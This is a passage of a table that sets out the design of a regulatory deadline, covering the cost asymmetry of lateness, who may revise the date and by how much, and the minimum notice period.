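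| Cost reasoning | Why being late is worse or better than being early, and for whom | A late year costs the public and industry together three times as much as an early one |
| Reviser | Who may change the date, when, by how much and on what evidence | The institute, once, by end-2028, by up to one year, after publishing the new evidence |
| Notice | The shortest warning that those bound will get | One year, so the earliest possible deadline is end-2029 |
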